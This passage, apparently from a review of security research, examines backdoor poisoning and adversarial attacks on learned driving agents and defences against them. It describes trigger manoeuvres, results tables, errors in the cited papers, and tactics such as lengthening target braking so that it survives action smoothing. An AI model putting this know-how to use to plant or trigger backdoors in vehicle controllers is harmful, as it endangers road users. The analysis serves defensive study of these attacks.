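| BC-Safe | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
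| BCQ | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| COptiDICE | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| CDT | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

Poisoned agents failed far more often with the trigger (80% of episodes) than without it (25%), averaged over cloning, BCQ and COptiDICE on the three tasks. Chen and colleagues summarise these results as a rise in failures from 0% to nearly 100%, but those figures describe COptiDICE on the easy task.

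The exception is behaviour cloning on the hard task, where the trigger lowered the return only from 219 to 193 and did not raise the failure rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that cloning may be less susceptible to this kind of attack, but the same algorithm was badly affected on the easy and medium tasks. Each setting had only one trained agent, so this one may just have failed to learn the trigger.

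BC-Safe failed twice as often with the trigger as without it on the same hard task, even though it filters its training data for safety. Chen and colleagues point out that the poisoned trajectories pass the filter because their recorded costs are low. The filter may even help the attacker. If it removes half of the genuine trajectories from a log that is 10% poisoned, the poisoned share rises to about 18%.

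CDT kept a return of about 145 on every task when the trigger appeared, much more than COptiDICE did. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because CDT chooses its actions partly at random and so sometimes avoids the target action. The way CDT handles rewards may also explain it. *TrojanTO* found that attacks that manipulate rewards are largely ineffective against sequence models such as CDT. The poisoned trajectories are also short, so their total reward is low, and an operator who asks CDT for a high return steers it towards other trajectories. If this explanation is right, asking the same poisoned agent for a lower return should make the backdoor stronger. CDT's resistance comes with weaker normal performance, since the clean CDT agent scored only 290 on the easy task, against 388 for COptiDICE.

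### How precise is the trigger?

Without the lookalikes in the training data, the poisoned agents failed in 78% to 100% of episodes in which cars performed a lookalike manoeuvre. An attacker who leaves the lookalikes out therefore gets an agent that crashes often enough for a developer to notice. With the lookalikes included, the agents failed in 13% or fewer of these episodes, and the real trigger still worked about as well as before.

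However, the test was easier than it sounds. Chen and colleagues recreated the test traffic from the same saved settings that had produced the training lookalikes, so the agent apparently faced manoeuvres it had already trained on. The lookalikes were also not very close to the trigger, since each car had to score below −15. If the score is a distance in metres, every car missed its square by about 15 metres or more. Manoeuvres that score between −15 and 0 went into neither group, and nobody has reported how the agent reacts to them.

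Moving the threshold closer to the trigger made the attack less reliable. At −10, the agent failed in 91% of the episodes in which two cars passed at once, down from 100%, probably because it confused manoeuvres it was supposed to treat differently.

The low failure rates in lookalike traffic are also a little strange. On the medium and hard tasks, the same kind of agent failed in 15% to 33% of episodes in ordinary traffic but in only 9% to 13% with lookalikes present. The averages over the four comparisons are 25% and 11%, and the difference is too large to be chance. Cars performing a close pass should not make driving safer, so the two sets of episodes probably differed in some other way, such as length. Until someone explains the difference, the 13% is weak evidence of how often the backdoor would misfire.

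Chen and colleagues also tried to limit the trigger to cars passing at 60 miles per hour, but the agent reacted to passes at speeds from 25 to 80 miles per hour. Adding passes at other speeds as lookalikes did not help.

This may be because the agent's inputs include its own speed and the distances to surrounding cars, but not those cars' speeds. Algorithms such as BCQ and COptiDICE normally choose an action from the current state alone, so they cannot distinguish a fast pass from a slow one. Such an agent may have learned to respond to something closer to "a car at this distance on each side" than to "two cars passing at once". If so, two cars that keep their positions beside it could set off the backdoor. Yu and Liu avoided this problem by giving their agent the other cars' speeds and a memory. Of the algorithms Chen and colleagues tested, only CDT receives a sequence of past states, and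 they don't report its results in the speed experiment separately.

### How rare is the trigger?

A backdoor stays hidden only if ordinary traffic seldom triggers it. Chen and colleagues accept that a developer cannot stop two cars from passing at once on a public road, so they looked for their three trigger manoeuvres in NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle paths recorded in 2005 and 2006. Simultaneous passing made up 0.13% of all passing events, and they conclude that the triggers are uncommon in everyday driving.

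That is one pass in about 770. A car that other vehicles pass 100 times a day would meet the trigger every 7.7 days on average. The chance of not meeting it in $n$ passes is

$$(1-0.0013)^n$$

which falls to 5% after about 2,300 passes, or 23 days. A developer with 50 such test cars would see it six or seven times a day. Since the poisoned COptiDICE agents failed every time two cars passed at once, long road tests might well expose the backdoor. If they didn't, 1,000 cars in service would meet the trigger about 130 times a day with no attacker present.

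Developers could still miss the backdoor. Those who test mainly in a simulator may never generate such a pass. An unexplained swerve also stands out only if the agent otherwise drives well. Clean COptiDICE agents already failed on about a fifth of their medium and hard trips, so one more failure would attract little attention.

The 0.13% figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 50,000 records, and Chen and colleagues do not say how many passing events those contained. They counted cases where two cars appeared 50 feet ahead at the same moment, one in each neighbouring lane, which differs from the temporal logic test used to build the trigger. A developer needs to know how often real traffic would trigger the poisoned behaviour. If the cars' positions alone can trigger it, regardless of speed, that could happen much more often than once in 770 passes.

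The figures for the other two manoeuvres, 0.100% and 0.065%, are even less informative. Both divide by the number of passing events, although neither manoeuvre is simply a kind of pass. For the overtaking trigger, Chen and colleagues looked for a single car that had been alongside and then moved in front. For the braking trigger, they looked for a car that stayed about 50 feet ahead for three seconds, which sounds more like ordinary following than braking. They did not count the coordinated two-car manoeuvres, which are presumably rarer than these single-car events.

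### Errors and missing tests

Some of the published numbers can't be right. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of the two target actions, the clean COptiDICE returns for the medium and hard tasks are swapped relative to the main results. Some, but not all, of the attack results are swapped too. The return for the hard task with two cars passing at once is 82 in one table and 51 in another. Differences between the medium and hard tasks are therefore unreliable.

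A worse problem is that, on the medium and hard tasks, every number for a single attacking car is identical to the corresponding number for two cars passing at once, to two decimal places. On the medium task, for instance, both have returns of 309.67 without the trigger and 42.58 with it. The single-car experiments used a different target action, braking instead of turning left, so at least one set of numbers must be a copying error. The remaining single-car results differ from the two-car ones and also show a 100% failure rate, so one car is probably enough to set off a backdoor, as Yu and Liu's results also suggest.

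A test of small, medium and large attacking cars has a similar flaw. The test is described as using only the easy task, but the clean returns listed for the three sizes match those of the easy, medium and hard tasks, so it is unclear what the experiment varied.

In mid-2026, neither the conference's page for the paper nor the first author's website showed a correction. The central result on the easy task holds up better than the rest. With the standard attacking cars, a lookalike threshold of −15 and a left turn as the target action, the paper consistently reports a return of 7 or 8 when two cars pass at once, and the failure rate is 100%.

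Chen and colleagues do not report how a clean agent responds to the trigger, so the manoeuvre itself could have caused some of the failures, though it could hardly explain a rise from 0% to 100% on the easy task. They also ran no physical test. They argue that real cars could perform the manoeuvres because the simulated ones obey vehicle dynamics. This is reasonable for two cars passing at once, but it does not show whether an agent with real, noisy sensors would recognise the manoeuvre.

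### The same manoeuvre with a clean controller

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) ran both of these tests on a much simpler driver, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. It uses a formula with a few adjustable numbers and no neural network, but engineers can tune those numbers from recorded data, and an attacker can poison the recordings. The poisoned controller keeps its distance normally but overreacts when the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a particular rhythm.

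In the simulated attack, the attacker drives in front, followed by an innocent car and then the victim. The attacker speeds up and slows down about once every 11 seconds. The innocent car also uses cruise control, so it copies these changes. The victim responds too late and too strongly. In one run at 72 kilometres per hour, it was still braking when the car ahead had begun to accelerate, then sped up to 100 while the car ahead was slowing again. It hit that car after about 12 seconds, and the attacker drove on undamaged.

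When the attacker accelerated by at most 3 metres per second squared, the two types of poisoned controller crashed in 33% and 78% of simulations. With accelerations of 3.5 to 5, both crashed every time. Clean controllers facing the same manoeuvres never crashed, so the poisoning caused the crashes. Moderate random errors in the attacker's acceleration did not change the crash rate, and 60% of the crashes still occurred with larger errors.

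Burbano and colleagues repeated the experiment with small robot cars driving at one metre per second in a laboratory. The robot with the poisoned controller hit the one in front in half of the trials when the leader varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, and in all of them when it varied by 0.5 or more. The clean controller never caused a collision. The tests used low speeds and only three runs per setting, but they are direct evidence that another vehicle's movement can trigger a backdoor through real sensors.

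Acero, a standard testing tool that searches for dangerous manoeuvres, had trouble finding the weakness. In 30 runs against each of the two poisoned controllers, it found one crash for one and none for the other. At each step, Acero picks whatever brings the cars closest to a collision, whereas this attack first lets the gap grow. A search that plans several steps ahead might do better.

These controllers are not reinforcement learning agents, and their backdoor works differently. It exaggerates a reaction that every cruise control has to some degree, while a poisoned neural network can link a manoeuvre to an unrelated action such as a left turn. The result supports the claim that other cars' movements can be a physical trigger, but it does not confirm the failure rates that Chen and colleagues found.

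### A rider who disappears from the forecast

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) used a moving road user to attack a driving world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of video. A second network plans a path from the world model's internal representation of the future. The attackers did not change the recorded paths or the second network's training.

The attacker edits eight-frame video clips. In the first four frames, they insert a delivery rider in yellow who comes towards the car, growing larger from frame to frame. They leave the last four frames unchanged, so the rider suddenly disappears. A world model trained on enough of these clips learns to predict that a yellow rider is about to vanish, so it gives the planner a forecast of an empty road.

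With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean clips. The rider vanished and the planner also kept going when it should have yielded in 86.2% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the clean system, so about 74 percentage points are attributable to the backdoor. On ordinary clips, the poisoned model's forecasts and planned paths scored slightly better than the clean model's, so the usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem.

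Colour mattered as well as movement. The combined failure rate was 24.6% when the rider wore blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle. Both are well below 86.2% but about twice the clean system's rate for the yellow rider, so the backdoor probably misfires on some ordinary cyclists. It is hard to say how often without a clean system's results for the blue rider and the bicycle.

The role of movement is less certain. When some clips showed the rider in only part of the first four frames, the combined rate fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. Longer exposure therefore helps, but a stationary rider on a yellow bicycle would also be visible in all four frames. Shuai and colleagues did not test this, so the trigger in *BadDreamer* may be closer to a painted mark than to a traffic manoeuvre.

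The tests were open-loop, on recorded video with a rider edited in, and the planner was trained by imitation, not offline reinforcement learning. A planned path counted as unsafe if it ended at least one unit further forward, so a car that creeps ahead counts the same as one that keeps its speed. The number of tests is also unclear. The appendix lists 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5% setting, but 92.5% of 28 is 25.9, which is not a whole number. Most of the percentages would fit a set of 80 clips. The margin of error on the main result would then be about 8 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between the poisoned and clean systems.

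## How do agents cope when only the test conditions are manipulated?

An agent trained on untampered driving data can still fail if someone interferes with it on the road. The attacker can alter the agent's observations as it drives or steer another car in a way the agent handles badly. Because the training data is intact, the attacker has no backdoor to trigger and has to exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training. Inspecting that data would therefore show no sign of the attack, and the appropriate test uses an agent trained on clean data.

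### Small changes to the agent's input

An attacker who has a copy of the agent's network can calculate its gradient, which shows how the error in the output would change if each input rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once:

$$\tilde s=s+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s\mathcal L(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $\mathcal L$ measures the error, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any input may change. Suppose the gap to a lorry is 20 metres, the car's speed is 15 metres per second and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. If the error grows with a longer gap and a lower speed, the attacker gives the agent 20.05 and 14.95 instead. Neither change does much alone, but the attacker shifts every input by the full amount in the direction that increases the error, and the effects add up.

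Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$s^{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}\Big(s^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s\mathcal L(s^{k})\big),\;s-\epsilon,\;s+\epsilon\Big)$$

If an input has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its true value, the clip function moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. PGD usually does more harm than FGSM under the same limit, because the most harmful direction changes as the input moves.

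Both methods need a correct answer to push the agent away from. A network trained to copy a driver has the recorded path as its correct answer, but a reinforcement learning policy has no such label. *Gimitest* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to treat the policy's most probable action as correct. For example, if the policy assigns braking a probability of 70%, the attacker looks for changes that lower that probability.

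### A test in a moving Audi

Mohan and colleagues applied both attacks to policies trained offline on recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each policy receives 97 numbers. Four describe the car's own motion, and three describe its position in the lane and the lane's curvature. Another 80 describe the ten nearest road users, with eight numbers each, and the last ten are flags that show which of the ten road-user slots hold a real object. The policy predicts the car's next 20 positions, which cover two seconds of driving if the steps match the recording rate of ten per second.

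The team compared a plain network trained by behaviour cloning, a transformer trained the same way, and a network trained partly to make its paths hard for a second network to distinguish from the driver's. None of them learns from recorded rewards, so they are related to offline reinforcement learning agents but are not examples of them. In the open-loop test, the policies predicted paths from inputs that an Audi Q8 built from its live sensor data, but the car did not follow those paths.

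Without an attack, the average and final displacement errors from the car's actual path were below 0.08 metres. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.05$ raised the final error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 raised it much further (see table, values in metres).

| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 |
| Transformer | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 |
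| Network trained to fool a second one | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 |

FGSM may do less harm here because it calculates its gradient only once, from a prediction that is almost exactly right, so the direction of the perturbation depends on a few centimetres of chance error. PGD recalculates the gradient after the path has started to deviate and can increase that deviation.

Mohan and colleagues conclude that the models differ markedly in robustness and that the plain network suffers most under PGD. The table gives little support for either claim. Averaged over the crossings, the final errors are 6.4, 6.3 and 6.4 metres, and the plain network had the smallest error of the three at crossing 1. They also write that the more complex crossings were consistently harder for every model, but crossing 2 was the worst for two models and the easiest for the transformer. Oddly, eight of the nine final errors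 under FGSM lie between 1.89 and 1.93 metres, although the networks and crossings differ, and Mohan and colleagues do not explain why.

The size of the attack is also hard to interpret, because the same limit of 0.05 applied to the raw value of every input, regardless of unit. A change of 0.05 metres per second in speed is trivial, but a change of 0.05 in curvature, if the unit is one per metre, turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack also alters the flags that mark whether an object is present, so a flag can be 0.95 instead of 1, and an empty slot can contain a road user five centimetres long. Each object's position and distance are separate inputs, so the attacker can make them contradict each other. Many of the altered states therefore could not occur in real traffic.

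The 8-metre error shows that these networks react strongly to small, carefully chosen changes, but not what someone could achieve by interfering with a sensor. Physically consistent changes might do less harm, or more if the attacker could shift another car's apparent position by a metre instead of five centimetres. Mohan and colleagues leave attacks on separate groups of inputs to future work. They also don't report a test with random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the error comes from choosing the direction of the changes well.

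In an open-loop test, a bad path chosen by the agent never affects the car's next input. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a closed-loop example, in which an adversary changes the observations of reinforcement learning agents, also by at most 0.05. Collisions there followed several attacked steps. BAFFLE's triggers likewise did more harm when they stayed in view.

### Rewriting recorded traffic

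Another driver cannot edit the agent's inputs but can choose where to drive. To look for dangerous choices, researchers take a recorded scene, keep the road and most of the traffic, and replace the future path of one car. But an unrestricted search for collisions finds paths in which the car spins on the spot or drives through buildings.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, present a generator called SAGE that deals with this in stages. A network trained to predict human driving first proposes 32 paths for the attacking car. SAGE rules out any path that leaves the road or hits another background vehicle. It scores the rest against the recorded path of the ego vehicle over a scene of length $T$:

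$$R=\begin{cases}10\,(1-t_{\text{coll}}/T) & \text{if the cars collide at time } t_{\text{coll}}\\ e^{-0.2\,d_{\min}} & \text{if they never get closer than } d_{\min}\text{ metres}\end{cases}$$

In a nine-second scene, a collision after three seconds scores 6.7 and a near miss at two metres scores 0.67. A penalty applies to harsh motion, such as accelerations well above 7 metres per second squared. Nie and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the network mainly for danger and another mainly for realism. A user can then blend the two copies' weights to choose how aggressive the traffic is.

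SAGE, at its most aggressive setting, caused a collision in 76% of scenes when the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path. When a reinforcement learning agent drove and could react, the collision rate was 28%, compared with 11% at the mildest setting. An older generator, CAT, caused slightly more collisions with the same agent (30%), but its penalty for crossing road lines was five times as high.

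ADV-0, from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), aims to lower the agent's return instead of causing a crash. If $P_0(y)$ is the probability that a normal driver would take path $y$, and $J(y)$ is the return the agent would then earn, the ideal attacker chooses paths with probability

$$P(y)\propto P_0(y)\,e^{-J(y)/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the attacker favours harmful paths. With $\tau = 10$, a path that leaves the agent with 30 points is 7.4 times as likely as an equally natural one that leaves it with 50. This attacker can also find failures that don't involve a collision, such as an agent that stalls at a junction. Running the simulator for every candidate would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates $J$ by comparing each candidate with paths the agent drove recently. The estimate ranked 80% of candidate pairs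 in the same order as a full simulation.

ADV-0 raised the collision rate of a trained agent from 16.8% in unaltered scenes to 40.7%. A simple rule that steers a car into the agent's path raised it to 69.6%. However, Nie and colleagues found that such rules produce very unrealistic motion, so the higher figure is not a better measure of an agent's weakness.

Some of the crashes may be unavoidable for any driver, because an attacking car's path can be drivable and still leave the ego vehicle no way to escape. Neither set of collision rates separates out these cases. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) addresses this by generating only scenes in which the ego vehicle can avoid a crash. An agent trained on unaltered recordings still crashed in 40.3% of its adversarial tests, so unavoidable scenes are unlikely to be the main reason for such high rates.

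### What agents gain from training in rewritten traffic

Both studies used recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the MetaDrive simulator. In the SAGE study, Nie and colleagues trained agents with the TD3 algorithm on 300 scenes and tested them on 70 others. During training, the share of rewritten scenes rose from 10% to 90%, and the attacks became more aggressive. The ADV-0 results are averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each, so one lucky agent affects them much less. The first two columns below come from the SAGE study and the last two from the ADV-0 study.

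| Training traffic | Collisions in SAGE scenes | Route completed in SAGE scenes | Crashes in ADV-0 scenes | Crashes in unaltered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings only | 44% | 62% | 37.4% | 20.9% |
| Including rewritten scenes | 31% | 69% | 28.9% | 15.9% |

In the SAGE test, the improvement amounts to about nine of the 70 scenes. *From Attacks to Curricula* reports a similar gain, with the crash rate falling from 40.3% to 31.4% in adversarial scenes and from 18.7% to 11.8% in normal ones. Training on attacks helps without making ordinary driving worse, but in all three studies the improved agents still crashed in roughly three out of ten attacked scenes.

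Part of the gain from adversarial training was specific to the generator, but most of the benefit of training with SAGE carried over to scenes made by CAT. In those scenes, agents trained with CAT crashed 29.8% of the time, compared with 30.7% for agents trained with SAGE and 45.4% for agents trained only on unaltered recordings. Slow driving can also make an agent look safe. Agents trained against a simple blocking rule collided in only 33% of SAGE scenes, but they drove about a third more slowly than the SAGE-trained agents and completed just half of the route.

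The ADV-0 study also tested agents on dangerous real recordings, selected by criteria such as two vehicles coming within 0.4 seconds of a collision. When the traffic reacted to the agent, near misses occurred in 63% of episodes after ADV-0 training and in 90% after training on unaltered recordings. This is better evidence of general skill than any test on generated attacks, because the danger did not come from the generator used in training.

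A theorem in the same study is less helpful. It bounds the return in real traffic from below by the return in adversarial traffic minus a penalty. If $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $D$ measures how far the attacker departs from normal driving, the penalty is

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this is $140\,V_{\max}\sqrt D$. The bound can guarantee a positive return only if $D$ is below about 0.00005, which allows almost no attack.

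### Do the results apply to offline agents?

The agents in the SAGE and ADV-0 training experiments learned online. Although the traffic came from a fixed set of recordings, the agents drove through each scene in the simulator, crashed and tried again. Applying the results to offline agents is therefore an inference.

Offline agents may well do worse than online ones, because they can't practise evasive manoeuvres that are missing from the log. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) compared three offline algorithms, including BCQ and IQL, with three online ones on simulated robots. The offline agents were more vulnerable when an adversary altered their actions. In driving, *V-Max* (2025) tested agents on Waymo scenes with noise added to the starting state. Behaviour cloning performed much worse with the noise, while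 an agent trained online performed only slightly worse.

The ADV-0 study provides a partial check because it also tested two pretrained planners that it treats as behaviour-cloning models. One of them, PlanTF, crashed in 22.0% of unaltered scenes and 42.0% of ADV-0 scenes, only slightly more often than the online agents trained on unaltered recordings (20.9% and 37.4%). Fine-tuning against ADV-0 lowered PlanTF's crash rate in attacked scenes to 29.3%, but that also requires interaction.

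Most tests of offline reinforcement learning agents use traffic that hasn't been altered to make them fail. In *From Imitation to Optimization*, a CQL agent had 7.4 times fewer collisions than the best behavior-cloned policy on 1,000 unseen Waymo scenes. *DiDrive* (2026) tested offline agents on an unfamiliar map with denser traffic. CQL succeeded in 70% of trips and TD3+BC in 35%, but CQL's average reward was low, apparently because it drove too cautiously.

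The closest direct test is in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*. Noguchi and Yamamoto trained camera-based agents on a fixed dataset from a simulator, then ran them in 20 dangerous scenes where another vehicle approaches from the side or front, or stops in the ego vehicle's path. Their main agent collided in 29.9% of episodes, compared with 38.2% to 90.6% for policies trained by imitation.

That agent was still a poor driver. In ordinary scenes it collided in 51.1% of episodes and completed only about half of the route on average. Another version, trained to copy the actions in its dataset, collided in 17.9% of the dangerous episodes but completed only 16% of the route in ordinary driving. An agent may have a low collision rate in such tests mainly because it stops readily.

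Training data affected the results more than whether the agent learned by offline reinforcement learning or imitation. The main agent learned from drives by an imitation policy with two levels of added noise. When random driving replaced the noisier half, the collision rate in the dangerous scenes rose to 74.7%, although the agent drove better in ordinary ones. Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that going straight looks good compared with random swerves, so the agent learns to keep going. No one had tampered with either dataset, so comparisons of algorithms under attack need to use the same data.

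These 20 scenes come from a standard set, and the other vehicle's path was not adapted to the agent's weaknesses. SAGE and ADV-0 use a search to adapt it. The published work includes no clear example of an offline reinforcement learning agent tested in traffic adapted this way.

### Fine-tuning under attack after offline training

The nearest substitute comes from simulated legged robots. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, trained policies offline with TD3+BC on expert recordings, then let them practise while an adversary altered their actions. The altered action is

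$$\tilde a=a+\delta\odot a$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. The adversary picks $\delta$ to do the most harm, with each entry between −0.3 and 0.3 for two of the robots and between −0.5 and 0.5 for the third. For a car, an entry of −0.3 would mean that the brakes deliver 70% of the requested force.

An offline agent has trouble learning to compensate for such a fault. If the brakes are weak, it should press harder than the recorded driver did, but its training penalises departures from the recorded actions, and the log contains no examples of weak brakes. Ayabe and colleagues therefore drop the penalty during fine-tuning and alter the actions with a fixed probability while the robot practises for a million steps. On the scale below, an expert scores 100 and a random policy 0.

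| Robot | Offline only, no attack | Offline only, attacked | Online from scratch under attack, attacked | Fine-tuned under attack, attacked | Fine-tuned under attack, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 111.1 | 13.7 | 57.0 | 83.5 | 84.3 |
| Running | 96.6 | 12.1 | 27.6 | 55.3 | 89.7 |
| Four-legged | 119.9 | −21.0 | 24.0 | 91.6 | 130.0 |

Fine-tuning under attack recovered much of the lost performance on all three robots. Starting from offline-trained policies also helped, since agents that learned from scratch under the same attacks did far worse. Extra practice alone does not explain the gain, because the hopping robot scored only 16.7 under attack after the same amount of fine-tuning without attacks.

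The hopping robot became more robust, but its score in normal conditions fell from 111.1 to 84.3. To limit this drop, Ayabe and colleagues tried raising the probability of an attack when the robot's score improved and lowering it when the score fell. After a million steps, the robot scored 100.2 in normal conditions and 87.9 under attack. But with another million steps of training, its score in normal conditions fell to 75.0 before recovering to 97.5.

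An attack on actions resembles a mechanical fault more than a false sensor reading or a hostile driver. In these experiments $\delta$ stayed the same throughout each episode, whereas a hostile driver can react to what the agent does. Fine-tuning a driving agent against a hostile driver would require a simulator with realistic traffic, so a developer who trained offline for lack of a good simulator could not use the method safely.

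## Can poisoned data or agents be detected and repaired?

A developer can check a driving log before training, limit the influence of suspicious records during training, examine the finished agent, or monitor the agent while it drives. Gong et al. and Chen et al. both tested existing defences against their own attacks on driving agents. Some defences did well in particular cases, but none worked reliably. Neither team reports adjusting its attack to get around a defence. An adaptive attacker, who knows which defence the developer uses, would probably do better than these attacks did.

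### Checking where the data came from

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different string. Gong and colleagues recommend that dataset owners publish a hash with each release, so that users can compare it with the hash of their own copy.

A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the owner calculated the hash, but the file may have contained poisoned data from the start. If a driver swerves on purpose during a recorded trip, the recording still gets a valid hash. The owner also has to publish the hash somewhere an attacker can't change it. Otherwise, someone who took over the owner's account could post a new hash beside the altered files.

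Provenance records can cover earlier steps. Each car could sign its recordings as it makes them, and the developer could log who changed what afterwards. Such records would expose the annotator in Chen and colleagues' threat model, who changes actions and rewards after the drive. They would also show that simulated trajectories did not come from a car. But they would not expose a supplier who staged the trigger manoeuvre on a real road with its own cars.

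Vehicle rules cover such controls only indirectly. UN Regulation No. 155, adopted in 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the EU, Japan and other markets. Manufacturers must manage cyber risks from development onwards and show how they handle risks from suppliers. The regulation's original list of threats includes attacks on servers, communication links and software updates, but it doesn't mention training data. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more specific and requires developers of high-risk AI systems to document where their training data came from and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning. These duties don't apply directly to vehicles that fall under EU type-approval law, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

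### Filtering and reweighting the log

Chen and colleagues' poisoned trajectories passed a filter that keeps only trajectories with a low safety cost. Length might be a better clue. In a plot of each trajectory's total reward against its total cost, the poisoned log looked almost the same as the clean one. They differed slightly where both totals are low, because poisoned trajectories are typically much shorter than normal ones. A filter could therefore flag recordings that end early without a crash. Chen and colleagues did not test such a filter, and an attacker who expected it could splice the manoeuvre into a full-length drive.

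Pandian and Kshetri (2026), in *dataRLsec*, propose giving suspicious trajectories less weight instead of removing them. The developer needs a small reference set of trajectories known to be clean. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these from the rest of the log. If it gives a trajectory the probability $d$ of coming from the reference set, the standard estimate of how typical that trajectory is of clean data is

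$$r=\frac{d}{1-d}$$

A trajectory with $d=0.6$ gets a ratio of 1.5 and one with $d=0.2$ gets 0.25, so the first has six times as much influence when the policy learns to copy the recorded actions. A small reference set will lack many rare manoeuvres, so the discriminator could give a low score to a genuine emergency stop as easily as to a poisoned one.

Pandian and Kshetri protect the reference set with a hash. If no hash is stored, the program calculates one from the set's current contents, so a set that had already been altered would pass every later check. The written description also stops training when the check succeeds, which is backwards. The paper shows a simulated running robot before and after poisoning but gives no results for the defence. Pandian and Kshetri concede that finely modelled attacks could cause difficulties.

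### Smoothing actions and adding noise to training

Chen and colleagues tested two defences that act on the training. The first replaces each recorded action with an average over three neighbouring time steps, to weaken sudden target actions. The second, DP-SGD, comes from privacy research and limits how much any single record can change the network. The table shows how poisoned COptiDICE agents drove when two cars passed at once. Each entry gives the mean return, with the mission violation rate (MVR) in brackets.

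| Target action | Task | No defence | Smoothing | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Easy | 35 (100%) | 319 (21%) | 36 (100%) |
| Braking | Medium | 55 (100%) | 198 (24%) | 60 (100%) |
| Braking | Hard | 66 (100%) | 206 (31%) | 67 (100%) |
| Left turn | Easy | 7 (100%) | 67 (100%) | 15 (100%) |
| Left turn | Medium | 51 (100%) | 73 (100%) | 54 (100%) |
| Left turn | Hard | 43 (100%) | 58 (100%) | 49 (100%) |

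Smoothing prevented most failures when the target action was braking and none when it was a left turn. Chen and colleagues suggest that a turn involves both speed and steering, which smoothing may not handle well enough. MetaDrive's action encoding offers a more concrete explanation. A single number controls both pedals, with positive values for the throttle and negative values for the brake. If the recorded values are 0.5, 0.5, −1, 0.5 and 0.5, the three-step average replaces the full braking with three steps of 0, so the car coasts briefly, then drives on.

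Steering doesn't cancel out in this way when the car is going straight. One step of full left lock becomes three steps at a third of the lock, and the car ends up pointing in roughly the same direction as it would without smoothing. A car can still reach its destination after slowing down for a moment, but not after leaving the road. If this explanation is right, an attacker could defeat smoothing even when the target action is braking, by making the braking last longer. Over ten braking steps, the average leaves the middle eight at full strength.

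Chen and colleagues don't report how the smoothed agents drive without the trigger. Clean agents never fail on the easy task, so the remaining 21% could come from what is left of the backdoor or from damage that smoothing does to ordinary driving.

DP-SGD works on the gradient $g$, the change to the network's weights that a record calls for. It scales down any gradient whose size exceeds a limit $C$, then adds random noise:

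$$\tilde g=g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}$$

Chen and colleagues set $C$ to 4 and the standard deviation of the noise to 0.25. They say DP-SGD failed because the poisoned records don't produce unusually large gradients, so clipping hardly affects them.

The noise doesn't help much either, because its direction changes randomly at each update while the poisoned records keep pushing the same way. If a tenth of the records are poisoned and each has a gradient of size 2, the average push is 0.2 per update. Over 10,000 updates, a constant push of that size would add up to 2,000, while the noise in that direction would typically add up to 25. Much stronger noise might hide the pattern, but it would also hide rare patterns that the agent needs to learn, such as how to react when a car cuts in. Chen and colleagues report only one setting.

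### Algorithms built to tolerate corrupted data

Some offline algorithms are designed for logs that contain errors. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) compared existing algorithms and found that IQL resisted three of four kinds of corruption, but not corrupted dynamics, where the log gives a false next state. If the log records that a car braked behind a lorry and was on an empty road one step later, the estimated value of braking jumps. A few such jumps produce extreme training targets, which dominate the updates when the algorithm uses a squared error. The paper's variant, Robust IQL, uses an error measure that grows more slowly for large errors, among other changes.

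The paper also proves that IQL is robust as long as the total amount of corruption grows more slowly than the number of steps in the log. A backdoor attack with a fixed poisoning rate doesn't meet this condition, because the corruption grows in proportion to the log. At a 10% rate, a log of 100,000 steps contains 10,000 poisoned steps, and a log of a million contains 100,000.

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) modifies the Decision Transformer in three ways. It randomly blanks parts of the network's internal representation during training, gives less weight to records the model predicts badly, and gradually replaces records that look wrong with the model's own predictions.

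Neither paper tests its method on driving or against a backdoor. Both methods mainly guard against records that stand out, and a backdoor's records may not stand out for long. BAFFLE's false rewards stay within the normal range, so they create no extreme targets. Its white square always appears with a harmful action, so a model that has learned this pattern predicts the poisoned records well, which gives no basis for reducing their weight. BAFFLE seriously harmed ordinary IQL on simulated robots, so a method that tolerates errors does not necessarily resist a backdoor.

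### Searching a trained agent for a backdoor

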